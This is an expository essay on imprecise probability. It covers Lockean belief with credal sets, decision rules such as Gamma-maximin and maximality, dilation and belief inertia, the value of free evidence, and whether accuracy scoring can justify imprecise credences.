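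In *On Lockean beliefs that are deductively closed and minimal change*, Flaminio, Godo and colleagues (2025) consider a single model with finitely many states, each with positive probability. They show that the conjunction of any accepted propositions is also accepted if and only if the least probable accepted proposition meets this condition: each state in which it is true is more probable than all the states in which it is false put together. For example, suppose tomorrow will be rainy, snowy or dry, with probabilities of 0.6, 0.35 and 0.05. With a threshold of 0.9, the least probable accepted proposition is "rain or snow". It meets the condition because rain and snow are each more probable than dry weather. The condition fails in the fair lottery because all ten results are equally probable.

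If every model in a credal set that supports two propositions also supports their conjunction, the agent can combine whatever she accepts, since she accepts only what all the models support. A credal set can also remove the lottery paradox by reducing what she accepts. Suppose she has no idea how the organisers will draw the ticket and includes a model for every way they might rig it. Then the lower probability that any given ticket will lose is 0, and she accepts only that one of the tickets will win.

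With a threshold of 1, an agent that accepts several propositions can also accept their conjunction, because any conjunction of propositions with probability 1 also has probability 1. But a model that gives every state a positive probability gives probability 1 only to logical truths. If the credal set contains even one such model, the agent can assert only logical truths.

### Belief as a choice that aims at accuracy

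Kalpak treats belief as an option whose payoff is its accuracy, building on work by Kenny Easwaran and Kevin Dorst. Say that a true belief scores 1, a false belief scores −9, and suspending judgement scores 0. On a model that gives a proposition probability x, believing it has an expected score of

x − 9(1 − x) = 10x − 9,

which is at least 0 exactly when x is at least 0.9. An agent with one model who maximises expected accuracy therefore follows the Lockean thesis. In general, if a true belief gains R and a false one loses W, the threshold is W/(R + W).

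Believing that it will rain has expected scores of 0.5, 0.2 and −0.5 on the agent's three models, and suspending judgement scores 0 on all of them. The lowest expected score for believing is below 0, so under Gamma-maximin she should suspend judgement. In general, the lower expectation of believing a proposition is ten times its lower probability, minus 9, which is at least 0 exactly when the lower probability is at least 0.9. Apart from ties, then, accepting a proposition only when every model supports it is the same as using Gamma-maximin for one belief at a time.

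E-admissibility and maximality allow the agent either to believe that it will rain or to suspend judgement. Molinari (2022), in *Imprecision and the representation of belief*, shows that maximality can permit both options whenever the interval contains the threshold, and that beliefs must then be checked together as well as individually. If a proposition's probability could be anything from 0 to 1, the agent may believe it or believe its negation, but not both, because believing both is certain to score −8. The conservative rule never has this problem, because a proposition and its negation cannot both have a lower probability of at least 0.9.

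Kalpak applies decision rules to whole sets of beliefs, adding up the scores of the individual beliefs, and proposes four tests for a rule:

- Unanimity: if a set of beliefs has the highest expected accuracy on every model, the rule permits it.
- Strong unanimity: if there are such sets, the rule permits only those.
- Safety: the rule never permits a set of beliefs if another is at least as good on every model and better on some.
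- Persistence: considering more propositions, or fewer, does not change which attitudes the agent may take to the rest.

E-admissibility and Gamma-maximin both satisfy unanimity. They fail strong unanimity and safety, but only because of ties. For example, suppose the models give rain every probability from 0.9 to 0.95. Under every model above 0.9, believing that it will rain is better than suspending judgement, and at 0.9 the two are equally good. Both rules permit belief, but they also permit suspending judgement. Kalpak removes these failures by ruling out in advance any set that violates safety, but this doesn't make either rule persistent.

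### Beliefs that hedge each other

Suppose one model gives X a probability of 0.8 and Y a probability of 0.2, while another gives X 0.2 and Y 0.8. The credal set contains both models and their averages. A true belief scores 1. The table gives expected accuracy on the two original models at two penalties for a false belief.

| The agent believes | False belief scores −1 | False belief scores −2 |
|---|---|---|
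| X only | 0.6 and −0.6 | 0.4 and −1.4 |
| Y only | −0.6 and 0.6 | −1.4 and 0.4 |
| Both X and Y | 0 and 0 | −1 and −1 |
| Neither | 0 and 0 | 0 and 0 |

With the smaller penalty, Gamma-maximin permits the agent to believe both X and Y, because believing both scores 0 on every model, the same as suspending judgement on both. But it does not permit her to believe only one. If she believes both and then stops considering Y, she has to give up her belief in X, although nothing she knows about X has changed.

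E-admissibility has the reverse problem with the larger penalty. If she is considering only X, she may believe it, because believing it is best on the model that gives X probability 0.8. Likewise, she may believe Y if she is considering only Y. But if she is considering both, she is not permitted to believe both, because that scores −1 on every model, while suspending judgement scores 0. Maximality fails persistence in the same way.

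Kalpak later concludes in *Imprecise decision theories for Lockeans* that persistence is not generally desirable for agents with credal sets. On every model here, the probability that X and Y are both true or both false is at most 0.4. So someone who minds a false belief more than she values a true one has good reason not to believe both, even if she could reasonably believe either. This is a convincing defence of E-admissibility's verdict.

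Gamma-maximin is harder to defend, and its problem is more serious than Kalpak's example suggests. Suppose the penalty for a false belief is again 9, and one model gives X a probability of 0.99 and Y 0.85, while the other gives X 0.85 and Y 0.99. Believing either proposition alone scores 0.9 on one model and −0.5 on the other, so an agent who considers them separately must suspend judgement on each. Believing both scores 0.4 on each model, so an agent who considers them together must believe both. Considering an additional proposition can therefore change an agent's attitude to the original one, although Kalpak reports that this never happens under Gamma-maximin. The proof assumes that the lower expectation of two beliefs together is the sum of their separate lower expectations, but it can be higher when the beliefs hedge each other.

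The conservative rule for assertion considers each proposition separately and accepts neither X nor Y, so the agent scores 0, although believing both would have scored 0.4 on every model. Elga's two bets have the same structure, since an agent can turn down each bet even though taking both would guarantee a gain. If the agent cares only about her total accuracy, she should believe both X and Y. But if a friend asks her whether X is true, it doesn't help the friend that she is more likely to be right about Y whenever she is less likely to be right about X. The conservative rule seems better for answering a single question.

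### Hedged assertions

An agent who can't assert that it will rain can still assert that rain is at least 85% likely. In Moss's framework, a belief is a set of probability functions, and this claim is a belief like any other. The agent can assert it if all her models belong to the set, so she doesn't need a threshold for acceptance.

Campbell-Moore and Konek give an example that supports treating such claims as beliefs. Two people think the Greenland ice sheet is between 60% and 90% likely to melt. One of them does some research and narrows the range to between 70% and 80%. It is natural to say that she now believes something the other does not, and on Moss's account this is literally true.

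Hedged assertions also avoid the lottery paradox. If every model satisfies each of two constraints, then every model satisfies both together. The agent can therefore say of all ten tickets at once that each is 90% likely to lose. She can also say that the hiker is either certain to have gone north or certain to have gone south, which an agent with a single model that gives each direction a probability of 0.5 cannot say.

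Adding models still never lets her say more, but her claims weaken gradually. A new model that gave rain a probability of 0.6 would reduce "at least 85% likely" to "at least 60% likely". If her models gave rain every probability from 0 to 1, she could say only that its probability was between 0 and 1.

A hedged claim is often enough to make a decision. Wheeler (2014), in *Character Matching and the Locke Pocket of Belief*, imagines a doctor whose patient has drunk from one of two bottles of poison. Rest is worth 1 if he drank from bottle A and 0.1 if he drank from bottle B. Pumping his stomach is worth 0 and 0.9 respectively. The patient can say only that bottle A is more likely. If its probability is a, rest is worth 0.1 + 0.9a and pumping is worth 0.9(1 − a), so rest is better whenever a is above 4/9. Rest is therefore better under all the doctor's models, including those in which bottle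 A is only slightly more likely than bottle B.

Wheeler concludes that the doctor fully believes that rest is the best treatment. This is correct if "best" means having the highest expected utility, and that is enough for her to choose a treatment. But rest will turn out better only if the patient drank from bottle A. The doctor doesn't know whether he did, so she cannot assert that rest will turn out better.

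Hedging recovers much of the information that the conservative rule leaves out, but a hedged assertion is about the probability of rain, not about whether it will rain. A dry day would make "it will rain" false without showing that rain had been less than 85% likely. Kyburg argues for accepting propositions outright because life is too short to calculate with probabilities all the time. Someone who hears that it will rain can stop considering the alternative, while someone who hears a range of probabilities still needs a rule for choosing. *Probabilistic Inference and Probabilistic Reasoning* (2013) uses both kinds of assertion. Asked whether a particular lottery ticket will win, the speaker says "no", but asked whether two particular tickets will both lose, the speaker admits to not knowing and gives the probability.

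### Accepting a number for a purpose

Moss also suggests that an agent with a credal set can act by identifying with one of the precise probabilities it allows and choosing as if it were hers. Lennertz (2022), in *Imprecise Credences and Acceptance*, explains this using Michael Bratman's idea of acceptance, which differs from Kyburg's. In Bratman's sense, to accept something is to take it for granted for a particular purpose, whether or not one believes it. A lawyer may accept that a client is innocent to conduct the defence, and someone planning a building project may accept that every subcontractor will charge the top of their estimated range. Unlike belief, acceptance can depend on practical needs and can reasonably vary between contexts.

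Suppose an agent's models put the probability of rain between 10% and 80%. If she is wearing a $3,000 suede coat, she should take an umbrella whichever number she accepts. But the number she accepts does affect whether she should take each of Elga's bets. If she accepts 80% when offered the bet against rain and 10% when offered the bet on rain, she refuses both and misses the guaranteed gain from taking them together. Moss thinks that people usually can't change their minds so quickly. Lennertz is less sure that this is impossible, but argues that constant switching would be irrational because it would defeat the purpose of accepting anything.

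Slower changes can be reasonable. In an example of Moss's, a woman's elderly mother will move in either with her or with her sister in a distant city, and she can't tell which would make her mother happier. One day she decides her mother would be happier with her, and refuses to trade five local bus tickets for 5,000 air miles. The next morning she has second thoughts, and refuses to trade 5,000 miles for six bus tickets. Both trades together would have gained her one ticket, but neither refusal seems irrational. Lennertz's account can explain this, although it sets no precise limit on how often she may change her mind.

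The accepted probability can even lie outside the credal set. If complicated weather models put the probability of rain between 51.073% and 54.924%, Lennertz thinks it is reasonable to accept 50% when deciding whether to carry a heavy umbrella on a hike, because the calculation is easier and the decision will be the same.

This gives an agent a way to act, but it does not entitle her to assert more. The agent whose models gave rain probabilities of 0.95, 0.92 and 0.85 could accept 0.92 for planning a picnic, and call the picnic off. If she then told a friend that it would rain, the friend would take this as a report of what her evidence supported, when it depended on which number she had picked.

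## How evidence can widen the range of models or leave it unchanged

An agent with one model learns by conditioning. When she discovers that E is true, her probability for X becomes p(X and E) / p(E). An agent with a credal set normally does the same for each of her models, leaving out any that gave E probability 0.

An agent who can say very little at first can sometimes say more as evidence comes in. But some evidence widens an interval whichever way it turns out, and some intervals stay just as wide however much evidence she collects.

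### The painted coin

The philosopher Roger White described a case of widening. An agent knows that a coin is fair but knows nothing about a proposition X, such as that a town she has never heard of has a cathedral, so her models give X every probability from 0 to 1. A friend who knows the answer paints over the coin, then writes whichever of "cathedral" and "no cathedral" is true on the heads side and the false one on the tails side. The friend tosses the coin, and the agent sees which words land face up.

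Let x be the probability that one of her models gives to X. The toss has nothing to do with the town, so the model divides its probability like this:

| | Heads | Tails |
|---|---|---|
| There is a cathedral | x/2, "cathedral" shows | x/2, "no cathedral" shows |
| There is no cathedral | (1 − x)/2, "no cathedral" shows | (1 − x)/2, "cathedral" shows |

The probability that "cathedral" shows is x/2 + (1 − x)/2, which is 1/2 whatever x is. Therefore

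p(heads | "cathedral" shows) = (x/2) / (1/2) = x,

and by the same reasoning, p(heads | "no cathedral" shows) = 1 − x. Before the toss, every model gives heads a probability of exactly 1/2. Afterwards the probability of heads ranges from 0 to 1, whichever words the agent sees. Statisticians call this dilation.

Before the toss, she can say that heads is 50% likely, so under Gamma-maximin she values a bet that pays 1 on heads at 0.5. After seeing the coin, she can say nothing about how likely heads is, so she values the same bet at 0.

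The words are irrelevant to how the coin landed only on the model where x is 1/2. Someone who was 90% sure of the cathedral, for example, should become 90% sure of heads on seeing "cathedral". White still finds the widening hard to accept, because the words seem irrelevant to how the coin landed. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Hart and Titelbaum suggest that people have poor intuitions about learning that one proposition is true if and only if another is, even when their probabilities are precise. That may explain why the widening seems odd here, though perhaps not in every case of dilation.

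### The argument from reflection

White also gives a more formal objection, based on Bas van Fraassen's reflection principle. The principle says, roughly, that if an agent knows what probability she will rationally have for a proposition later, she should have that probability now. The agent with the painted coin knows that her interval for heads will be 0 to 1 whatever she sees. The principle therefore requires it to be 0 to 1 already, even though she knows the coin is fair. White concludes that she should not have had an imprecise opinion about the cathedral.

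She cannot avoid the problem by narrowing her opinion about the cathedral to 1/2 when she sees the coin. The words on the coin give her no evidence about the town, and she would make the same change whichever words she saw, so the reflection principle would again require her to make it in advance.

James Joyce replies that the agent's final state depends on what the coin shows. A model that gave the cathedral a probability of 0.9 gives heads 0.9 if "cathedral" shows and 0.1 if "no cathedral" shows, so the two credal sets differ even though their intervals match. Topey objects in *Coin flips, credences, and the Reflection Principle* that this difference is irrelevant. He imagines Mark, who cannot remember who came to his party. Mark gives a probability of 0.3 that Amanda came, and 0.7 each for Becky and Carl. A friend promises to tell him tomorrow either that Amanda came if and only if Becky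 did, or that Amanda came if and only if Carl did. On Topey's figures, either message will raise Amanda's probability to 0.5. Topey thinks Mark should clearly move to 0.5 now, even though his other opinions will depend on which message he gets.

This parallel is weaker than it looks. On a single model, the present probability of a proposition is the average of its possible future probabilities, weighted by how likely each piece of evidence is. If both possible future probabilities are 0.5, their average is 0.5, so Mark contradicts himself if he stays at 0.3 after hearing the promise. The models of the painted coin contain no such contradiction, because on each of them the average for heads is ½x + ½(1 − x) = 1/2, which is the probability it had at the start.

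Topey also argues that Joyce's reply commits the agent to different attitudes to X and to not-X before the toss, although her evidence treats them alike. A defender of credal sets can accept this. The agent's intervals for X and not-X are the same, but any model that gives one a high probability gives the other a low one. She is therefore undecided rather than indifferent between a bet on X and a bet on not-X.

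### Where the extra uncertainty comes from

Dilation can occur even without numerical probabilities. In *Comparative Opinion Loss*, Eva and Stern study agents who make only judgements of the form "I am at least as confident in p as in q". Suppose such an agent considers heads and tails equally likely on a fair coin, and has no opinion about whether a second coin, of unknown bias, will land black or grey. She then learns that the first coin landed heads if and only if the second landed black. She must now be exactly as confident in heads as in black, and in tails as in grey. If she still has no opinion about black versus grey, she can no longer have an opinion about heads versus tails. So anyone who lets an agent suspend judgement about the second coin faces a similar problem, with or without credal sets.

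Dilation can also occur without the agent becoming more uncertain overall. *Distention for Sets of Probabilities* (Stewart and Nielsen 2022) measures the disagreement between two models by the largest gap between their probabilities for any proposition. Say one model gives the cathedral a probability of 0.1 and another gives it 0.9. The largest gap is 0.8 both before and after the toss, although the models agreed about heads before it and now disagree about heads as much as they do about the cathedral. The paper also constructs the reverse case, in which the largest gap grows from 0.1 to about 0.17 or 0.11, depending on the evidence, although no proposition's interval dilates.

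Dilation still leaves an agent worse off in practice when she has to bet on heads or say how likely it is. In *Uncertainty, learning, and the “Problem” of dilation*, Bradley and Steele consider two ways of avoiding this, a different updating rule and a ban on credal sets that can dilate. In a later paper, *Can free evidence be bad?* (2016), they keep the usual rule because they do not think dilation is a good reason to abandon it. A ban would also force the agent here to give up either her ignorance about the town or her knowledge that the coin is fair.

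### Belief inertia

Evidence can also fail to move an interval at all. Suppose a coin is one of two kinds. The first kind lands heads 90% of the time and the second 10% of the time, and the agent has no idea which kind she has. She tosses it ten times and gets ten heads. If a model gave the first kind a probability of x, Bayes' rule gives it a new probability of

0.9¹⁰x / (0.9¹⁰x + 0.1¹⁰(1 − x)).

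The new probability is 0 when x is 0 and 1 when x is 1, and it changes continuously with x, so it takes every value in between. If x ranged from 0 to 1 before the tosses, the new probability still ranges from 0 to 1. Philosophers call this belief inertia.

Ten heads multiply each model's odds in favour of the first kind by 9¹⁰, or about 3.5 billion, so an initial probability of about one in 3.5 billion becomes 1/2. But however strong the evidence, the credal set contains models whose initial probability for the first kind was so low that it remains low after updating. Excluding the values 0 and 1 would make no difference, because the set would still contain models with probabilities arbitrarily close to them.

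According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Peter Walley regarded complete ignorance as a trivial state and thought it natural that an agent who starts there learns nothing. Susanna Rinard argues that complete ignorance is never a legitimate state of belief. Even a slight retreat from complete ignorance makes a great difference. If x ranged only from 0.001 to 0.999, the odds in favour of the first kind after ten heads would exceed three million to one under every model.

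Inertia takes an even simpler form with the coin whose chance of heads lies between 0.4 and 0.7. Each model in that credal set treats the chance as known, so the tosses are independent and past results don't change the probability of heads on the next one. After a thousand heads in a row, the interval for the next toss would still be 0.4 to 0.7. Updating each model separately does not compare the models, so an agent can learn from tosses only if past results can change the probabilities within individual models or if she discards some models.

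### Starting from almost nothing

Walley's imprecise Dirichlet model takes the first course. Each model in the credal set works as if it had already seen s imaginary tosses, a fraction t of which landed heads. After n heads in N real tosses, its probability of heads on the next toss is

(n + st) / (N + s).

The agent fixes s and lets t take every value between 0 and 1. Before any tosses, the formula gives t, so the interval for heads is 0 to 1. After N tosses, the interval runs from n/(N + s) to (n + s)/(N + s). Its width is s/(N + s), which shrinks towards 0 as N grows.

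| Tosses seen | s = 1 | s = 2 | s = 4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0 to 1 | 0 to 1 | 0 to 1 |
| 8 heads in 10 | 0.73 to 0.82 | 0.67 to 0.83 | 0.57 to 0.86 |
| 80 heads in 100 | 0.79 to 0.80 | 0.78 to 0.80 | 0.77 to 0.81 |

With s = 2, the agent's credal set puts the probability of heads on the next toss between 8/12 and 10/12 after 8 heads in 10 tosses, and between 80/102 and 82/102 after 80 heads in 100. She can say that heads is at least 75% likely only in the second case. The proportion of heads is the same in both cases, so the difference in what she can assert comes from the amount of evidence.

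She avoids belief inertia even though her interval for the first toss was as wide as possible. The derivation of inertia assumed that, under any given hypothesis, all the models assign the evidence the same probability, and Walley's models do not. A model with t close to 0 initially puts almost all its probability on the coin rarely landing heads, but with s = 2 this prior has the weight of only two imaginary tosses. One real head raises the probability of another from about 0 to about 1/3. The credal set excludes any model that would need thousands of heads to change its probabilities substantially.

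The agent therefore has to choose s, and she can't learn the right value from the tosses. One argument for 2 is that the interval then always contains the probabilities of heads that three standard single models give. After 8 heads in 10 tosses, these are 0.75, about 0.77 and 0.8. The first comes from treating every possible bias as equally likely, so a Bayesian who starts with that assumption can say after ten tosses that heads is at least 75% likely. If 80% of tosses continue to land heads, the agent with s = 2 can't say this until she has seen thirty tosses. In general, she needs 15s tosses.

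It seems clear that she should choose s before she sees the data. Otherwise, after the first ten tosses, she could pick s = 0.5 to raise the lower probability to 0.76 and say what she had hoped to say. It is less clear that the choice should be hers alone. Someone who relies on what she says might reasonably ask for a larger s, and she can at least use the formula to calculate how much extra evidence she would then need.

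An agent could also narrow her credal set without new evidence. Builes, Horowitz and Schoenfield, in *Dilating and Contracting Arbitrarily*, argue that an agent who cares only about accuracy may move from a set to one of its members, but may not move from a single model to a set. They imagine Delia, whose evidence supports a probability of 0.1 for intelligent life on other planets. She would enjoy believing in it, so she widens her opinion to the range from 0 to 1 and then settles on 0.9. They object to the widening but allow the narrowing. On their view, the agent with s = 2 could adopt the model with t = 1/2 after ten tosses and say that heads is 75% likely. But the listener would then be relying on her choice of t as well as on the tosses.

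### Discarding models that predicted badly

The other course is to remove models that fit the evidence poorly. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy outlines such a rule, inspired by work of Nic Wilson and Marco Cattaneo, and says that it needs more development. In a simple version, the agent finds the model that gave the evidence the highest probability and discards every model that gave it less than, say, a tenth of that probability.

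This deals with the example of the coin of two kinds. The probability a model assigns to ten heads is almost exactly proportional to x, its prior probability that the coin is of the first kind. The agent therefore discards every model with x below about 0.1, and every remaining model now assigns the first kind a probability close to 1.

The rule also works for models that treat the chance of heads as known. Suppose there is one for every chance h from 0 to 1. The probability of a particular sequence with 8 heads in 10 tosses is h⁸(1 − h)², which is highest when h is 0.8. With a cutoff of a tenth, the rule keeps the models with h from about 0.47 to 0.97. After 80 heads in 100 tosses, it keeps those from about 0.71 to 0.88. The agent still cannot say that heads is at least 75% likely, although she could with s = 2 in Walley's model. With a cutoff of a half, she could barely say it. What she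 can say therefore depends on the cutoff, as it did on s, and she should choose the cutoff in advance for the same reason.

She also has to keep a record of the models she discards, so that later evidence can bring them back. If the first three tosses land tails, the cutoff of a tenth removes every model with a chance of heads above about 0.54. If she discarded those models for good, she could never put the chance higher than that, even if 80 of the next 97 tosses landed heads. She should instead test the original set against all the evidence each time.

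Discarding models is what Moss calls a global rule, because it applies to the credal set as a whole rather than to each member separately. She compares such rules to a director telling a marching band to spread out and fill a football field, which no single player could do. She proposes global rules to answer belief inertia, White's argument from reflection, and bad choices about gathering evidence. A cutoff answers only belief inertia. Every model of the painted coin gave "cathedral" a probability of exactly 1/2, so none predicted better than another, and the agent has no reason to discard any.

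### Paying not to know

Dilation matters most when an agent has to decide whether to look at the evidence. I. J. Good proved in 1967 that, for an agent with a single model, free evidence never lowers the expected value of a decision. If she looks first, she can choose the best option given what she sees, which on average is worth at least as much as the single option she would have chosen without looking. The theorem assumes that looking does not change what the options are worth. This assumption can fail for someone about to read a detective novel, who may enjoy it less after learning who the murderer is.

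Bradley and Steele illustrate the theorem with two urns of marbles. The first holds 8 black and 2 white, and the second holds 2 black and 8 white. A fair coin decides which urn a marble will come from, and the agent can take a bet that wins 3 if the marble is black and loses 1 if it is white. If she does not know which urn it is, the bet has an expected value of 1. If she finds out first, she will bet on the first urn, where the bet is worth 2.2, and decline on the second, where it is worth −0.2, so her expected payoff is 1.1.

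Now suppose she knows only that there are ten black and ten white marbles in total. Her models include every way of dividing them between the urns. The probability of black is still exactly 1/2 before she knows which urn the coin has picked, but it dilates to the range from 0 to 1 when she finds out. She can learn which urn it is for free, or pay a small amount to remain ignorant. Her later choices look like this, leaving out the payment:

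| What she knows when she chooses | Value of betting | Value of declining | Choice under Gamma-maximin |
|---|---|---|---|
| Not which urn it is | exactly 1 | 0 | Bet |
| It is the first urn | −1 to 3 | 0 | Decline |
| It is the second urn | −1 to 3 | 0 | Decline |

Reasoning backwards, she sees that she will decline the bet and get 0 if she finds out, and will bet and get 1 if she doesn't. Under Gamma-maximin she should therefore pay any amount below 1 not to find out.

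At the start, she would accept a plan to learn which urn it is and bet anyway, because that plan is worth 1 on every model. But she can foresee that she will not follow it. If she learns that it is the first urn, the worst case is that all the white marbles are in the first, and if she learns that it is the second, the worst case is that they are all in the second. These worst cases cannot both be true, but she will refuse to bet whichever urn it turns out to be. She pays to avoid the information because she expects to respond to it in a way she now considers a mistake.

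### Seidenfeld's argument and a partial rescue

Teddy Seidenfeld traced the problem to independence, the axiom that Gamma-maximin gives up. His argument, which Bradley and Steele present in general form, applies to the earlier coin, whose chance of heads is between 0.4 and 0.7. Option A pays 1 if that coin lands heads, and option C pays 1 if it lands tails. A second coin, known to be fair, decides whether the agent receives A or chooses between A and C. If she chooses after seeing the fair coin land, she prefers A, because its lowest expected value is 0.4 and C's is 0.3, so she gets A either way. If she has to choose in advance, she picks C, because an equal mixture of A and C is worth 0.5 on every model. She will therefore pay up to 0.1 to choose in advance. An agent who ranks all her options faces a case like this whenever mixing two options with a third reverses her preference between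 them.

Maximality keeps independence and gives up the complete ranking, and Bradley and Steele prove that under it, learning free evidence is always permissible. In the urn case, the agent may either bet or decline once she knows which urn it is, so she cannot predict what she will do. On the model where all the black marbles are in the first urn, learning could be worth any of four amounts:

- 1.5 if she bets only on the first urn
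- 1 if she bets on either
- 0 if she bets on neither
- −0.5 if she bets only on the second

Not learning is worth 1 minus the payment, which is neither above all four amounts nor below all of them. In general, for any model, the agent may later choose the options that are best on that model after each piece of evidence. By Good's theorem, choosing them would be worth at least as much on that model as not learning. So there is no model on which not learning is better than every way learning might turn out, and the same holds for E-admissibility.

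This only partly solves the problem, because maximality still permits her to pay not to learn which urn it is. She may even pay 1.4, since that leaves her with −0.4, which is better than the −0.5 that learning could bring on one of the models. Yet she could have guaranteed herself 0 by learning which urn it was and declining to bet. Bradley and Steele accept that the rule sometimes permits such payments, and argue that no plausible rule for credal sets does better.

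Their argument depends on the assumption that the agent can only predict her later choices. If she can instead choose a whole plan, as in Bewley's theory, paying for ignorance is impermissible under maximality, because learning which urn it is and betting anyway is worth 1 on every model, and paying for ignorance is worth less. An agent who follows Gamma-maximin could adopt the same plan, but she would have to break her own rule to carry it out, since under that rule she must decline the bet once she knows the urn. Under maximality, betting is still permissible at that point, so she only has to stick to her plan.

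## Whether the aim of accuracy can justify imprecision

An agent with a credal set may miss safe gains and may pay to avoid free evidence. Many defenders of credal sets accept these consequences because they think an agent with weak evidence should have an imprecise opinion, however it affects her bets. James Joyce also holds that the point of following the evidence is to have accurate opinions. If both views are right, an imprecise opinion should sometimes be the best way to be accurate. But several results published since 2012 suggest that considerations of accuracy never give an agent reason to prefer an imprecise opinion to every precise one.

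### How to score a forecast

A scoring rule gives a forecast a penalty that depends on what happens. Under the Brier score, an agent who gives heads a probability of q has a penalty of (1 − q)² if the coin lands heads and q² if it lands tails. If her real probability for heads is p, her expected penalty is

p(1 − q)² + (1 − p)q² = (q − p)² + p(1 − p).

The last term does not depend on q, so only announcing p minimizes her expected penalty. A scoring rule is strictly proper if the honest forecast always has a lower expected penalty than any other forecast. Some natural rules fail this test. Suppose the penalty is the distance from the truth, which is 1 − q on heads and q on tails. An agent who gives heads a probability of 0.6 then expects a penalty of 0.48 if she is honest, but only 0.4 if she claims to be certain of heads.

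Mayo-Wilson and Wheeler explain in *Scoring imprecise credences* that Bruno de Finetti used strictly proper scores to get honest forecasts from people, whereas Joyce uses scores to measure how far an opinion is from the truth. Joyce defends the rules of probability by arguing that for every precise opinion that breaks them, some opinion that obeys them dominates it. One opinion dominates another if it is at least as accurate whatever happens and more accurate in at least one case. For example, someone who gives heads and tails a probability of 0.6 each has a total Brier penalty of 0.52 however the coin lands, while someone who gives them 0.5 each has a penalty of 0.5.

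### Why some precise forecast always ties

Schoenfield (2017), in *The Accuracy and Rationality of Imprecise Credences*, gives a simple proof that this kind of argument cannot support imprecision. An agent knows only that a coin's chance of heads is between 0.05 and 0.95, and Joyce thinks the agent's credal set should cover that interval. Suppose penalties run from 0 for certainty in the truth to 1 for certainty in a falsehood.

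1. If the coin lands heads, the interval has some penalty r between 0 and 1.
2. As a precise forecast for heads rises from 0 to 1, its penalty on heads falls from 1 to 0 without any jumps. Some precise forecast q therefore has a penalty of exactly r on heads. Under the Brier score, for example, q is 0.5 if r is 0.25.
3. If the interval had a lower penalty than q on tails, it would dominate q. If it had a higher one, q would dominate it.
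4. Neither can dominate the other, because each is sometimes the right opinion to have. An agent who knows that the chance is q should forecast q, and on Joyce's view an agent who knows only the interval should adopt the interval.
5. The two therefore have the same penalty on tails as well.

Since q is exactly as accurate as the interval whatever happens, Schoenfield concludes that accuracy can't require the agent to adopt the interval. It also follows that no such score is strictly proper, because an agent whose real opinion is the interval does just as well by announcing q. Seidenfeld, Schervish and Kadane had proved a similar result in 2012.

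The proof assumes that the score is a single number, changes continuously, and depends only on the agent's opinion and the outcome. Defenders of imprecision have questioned all of these assumptions and the requirement of strict propriety.

### Using more than one number

According to Mayo-Wilson and Wheeler, Joyce himself denies that a single number can measure the accuracy of an imprecise opinion. One could use a set of numbers instead. If the coin lands heads, an interval from 1/3 to 2/3 would then have every Brier penalty from 1/9 to 4/9. A forecast of 0.5 has a penalty of 1/4, which falls within that range, so neither is clearly more accurate.

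Schoenfield has a second argument that applies to any kind of score if the interval is centred on 0.5. The agent then has the same interval for heads as for tails. If the score depends only on her opinions and on which propositions are true, the interval must get the same score whether the coin lands heads or tails. So must a forecast of 0.5. If either were more accurate than the other on heads, it would therefore also be more accurate on tails, and would dominate the other. The argument does not cover an interval such as 0.4 to 0.7. Berger and Das, in *Accuracy and Credal Imprecision*, extend it to any number of outcomes, as long as the agent has the same interval for each. A defender of the interval can say that it and the precise forecast are incomparable, but Berger and Das reply that accuracy then gives the agent no reason to choose the interval.

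Seidenfeld, Schervish and Kadane proposed a score with two parts. As Berger and Das describe it, an agent who reports an interval from x to y has these penalties:

| Outcome | First penalty | Second penalty |
|---|---|---|
| Heads | (1 − x)² | 1 + (1 − y)² |
| Tails | 1 + x² | y² |

The second penalty matters only when reports tie on the first. Suppose the agent's models put the chance of heads between 0.4 and 0.7, and she follows Gamma-maximin. Her worst expected first penalty is x² − 0.8x + 1, which is lowest when x is 0.4. Her worst expected second penalty is y² + 1.4(1 − y), which is lowest when y is 0.7. Her best report is therefore the honest one, because the two penalties have different least favourable models. If the penalties were added, her best report would be the single probability 0.5.

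This score gives an agent a reason to be honest only if she already judges her reports by the worst case, so it can't give her a reason to be cautious in the first place. Berger and Das also object that the score for several propositions depends on the order they are listed in. If heads is listed first, a forecast of 0.5 for both heads and tails counts as more accurate when the coin lands heads than when it lands tails.

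### Settling for a tie

Mayo-Wilson and Wheeler consider giving up continuity. A score might reasonably jump when an interval shrinks to a single number, since the change can reflect much better evidence. But they prove that a score meeting the other conditions would have to be discontinuous almost everywhere, so a few jumps are not enough. Allowing infinite penalties does not help either.

They recommend giving up strict propriety instead. On their view, a rational agent never thinks another opinion is more accurate than her own, but she may think another is equally accurate. Strict propriety is useful to an experimenter who wants honest answers, but they see no reason why someone only forming her own opinions needs it. They then prove that any score meeting this weaker condition and several other plausible ones gives an interval the same score as a single number within it. If that number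 is the midpoint, complete ignorance about a coin gets the same accuracy score as a forecast of 0.5.

Accuracy, then, counts neither for nor against imprecision. Mayo-Wilson and Wheeler instead defend imprecision by appealing to evidence. They imagine a historian, Alison, who knows that the American president Chester Arthur wore mutton chops, and Bill, who thinks every nineteenth-century president did. The two beliefs about Arthur are equally accurate, but Alison's is better supported. This defence is reasonable, but it gives up Joyce's claim that accuracy explains why people should follow their evidence.

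Berger and Das argue that some imprecise opinions do not even achieve a tie. Suppose an agent knows nothing about the bias of a four-sided die, so her interval for each face is 0 to 1. If the score treats that interval as the number c, her opinion is as accurate as giving each face a probability of c. The same is true of a five-sided die. But 4c and 5c cannot both equal 1, so for at least one die these numbers break the rules of probability, and some precise opinion dominates hers. For example, if c is 0.5, her total Brier penalty for the four-sided die is 1 whichever face it lands on, while the penalty for giving each face a probability of 1/4 is only 0.75.

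This argument assumes that the accuracy of a whole opinion depends only on the accuracy of its parts, scored separately. Defenders of credal sets have good reason to reject this assumption, because separate intervals leave out how the probabilities are related. Berger and Das reply that their extension of Schoenfield's symmetry argument does not need it. That argument shows at most that accuracy can't favour the credal set over equal probabilities, not that the set is less accurate.

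### Giving more weight to avoiding error

Carr (2015), in *Chancy Accuracy and Imprecise Credence*, points out that people usually measure the distance to a large object by its nearest point. A museum inside a park, for example, is no distance from the park. If we measured an interval's distance from the truth this way, an agent should adopt the interval from 0 to 1 for everything she is unsure about, because it always contains the truth.

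Jason Konek avoids this result by taking a weighted average of the penalties for the interval's most accurate and least accurate members. Let α be the weight on the most accurate member. An agent who cares more about avoiding error than about getting close to the truth has an α above 1/2. As Berger and Das calculate, an interval from 0.2 to 0.8 then has a penalty of

0.04α + 0.64(1 − α) = 0.64 − 0.6α

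however the coin lands. With α at 0.75, this is 0.19, which is lower than the 0.25 for a precise forecast of 0.5. Here an imprecise opinion really does dominate a precise one.

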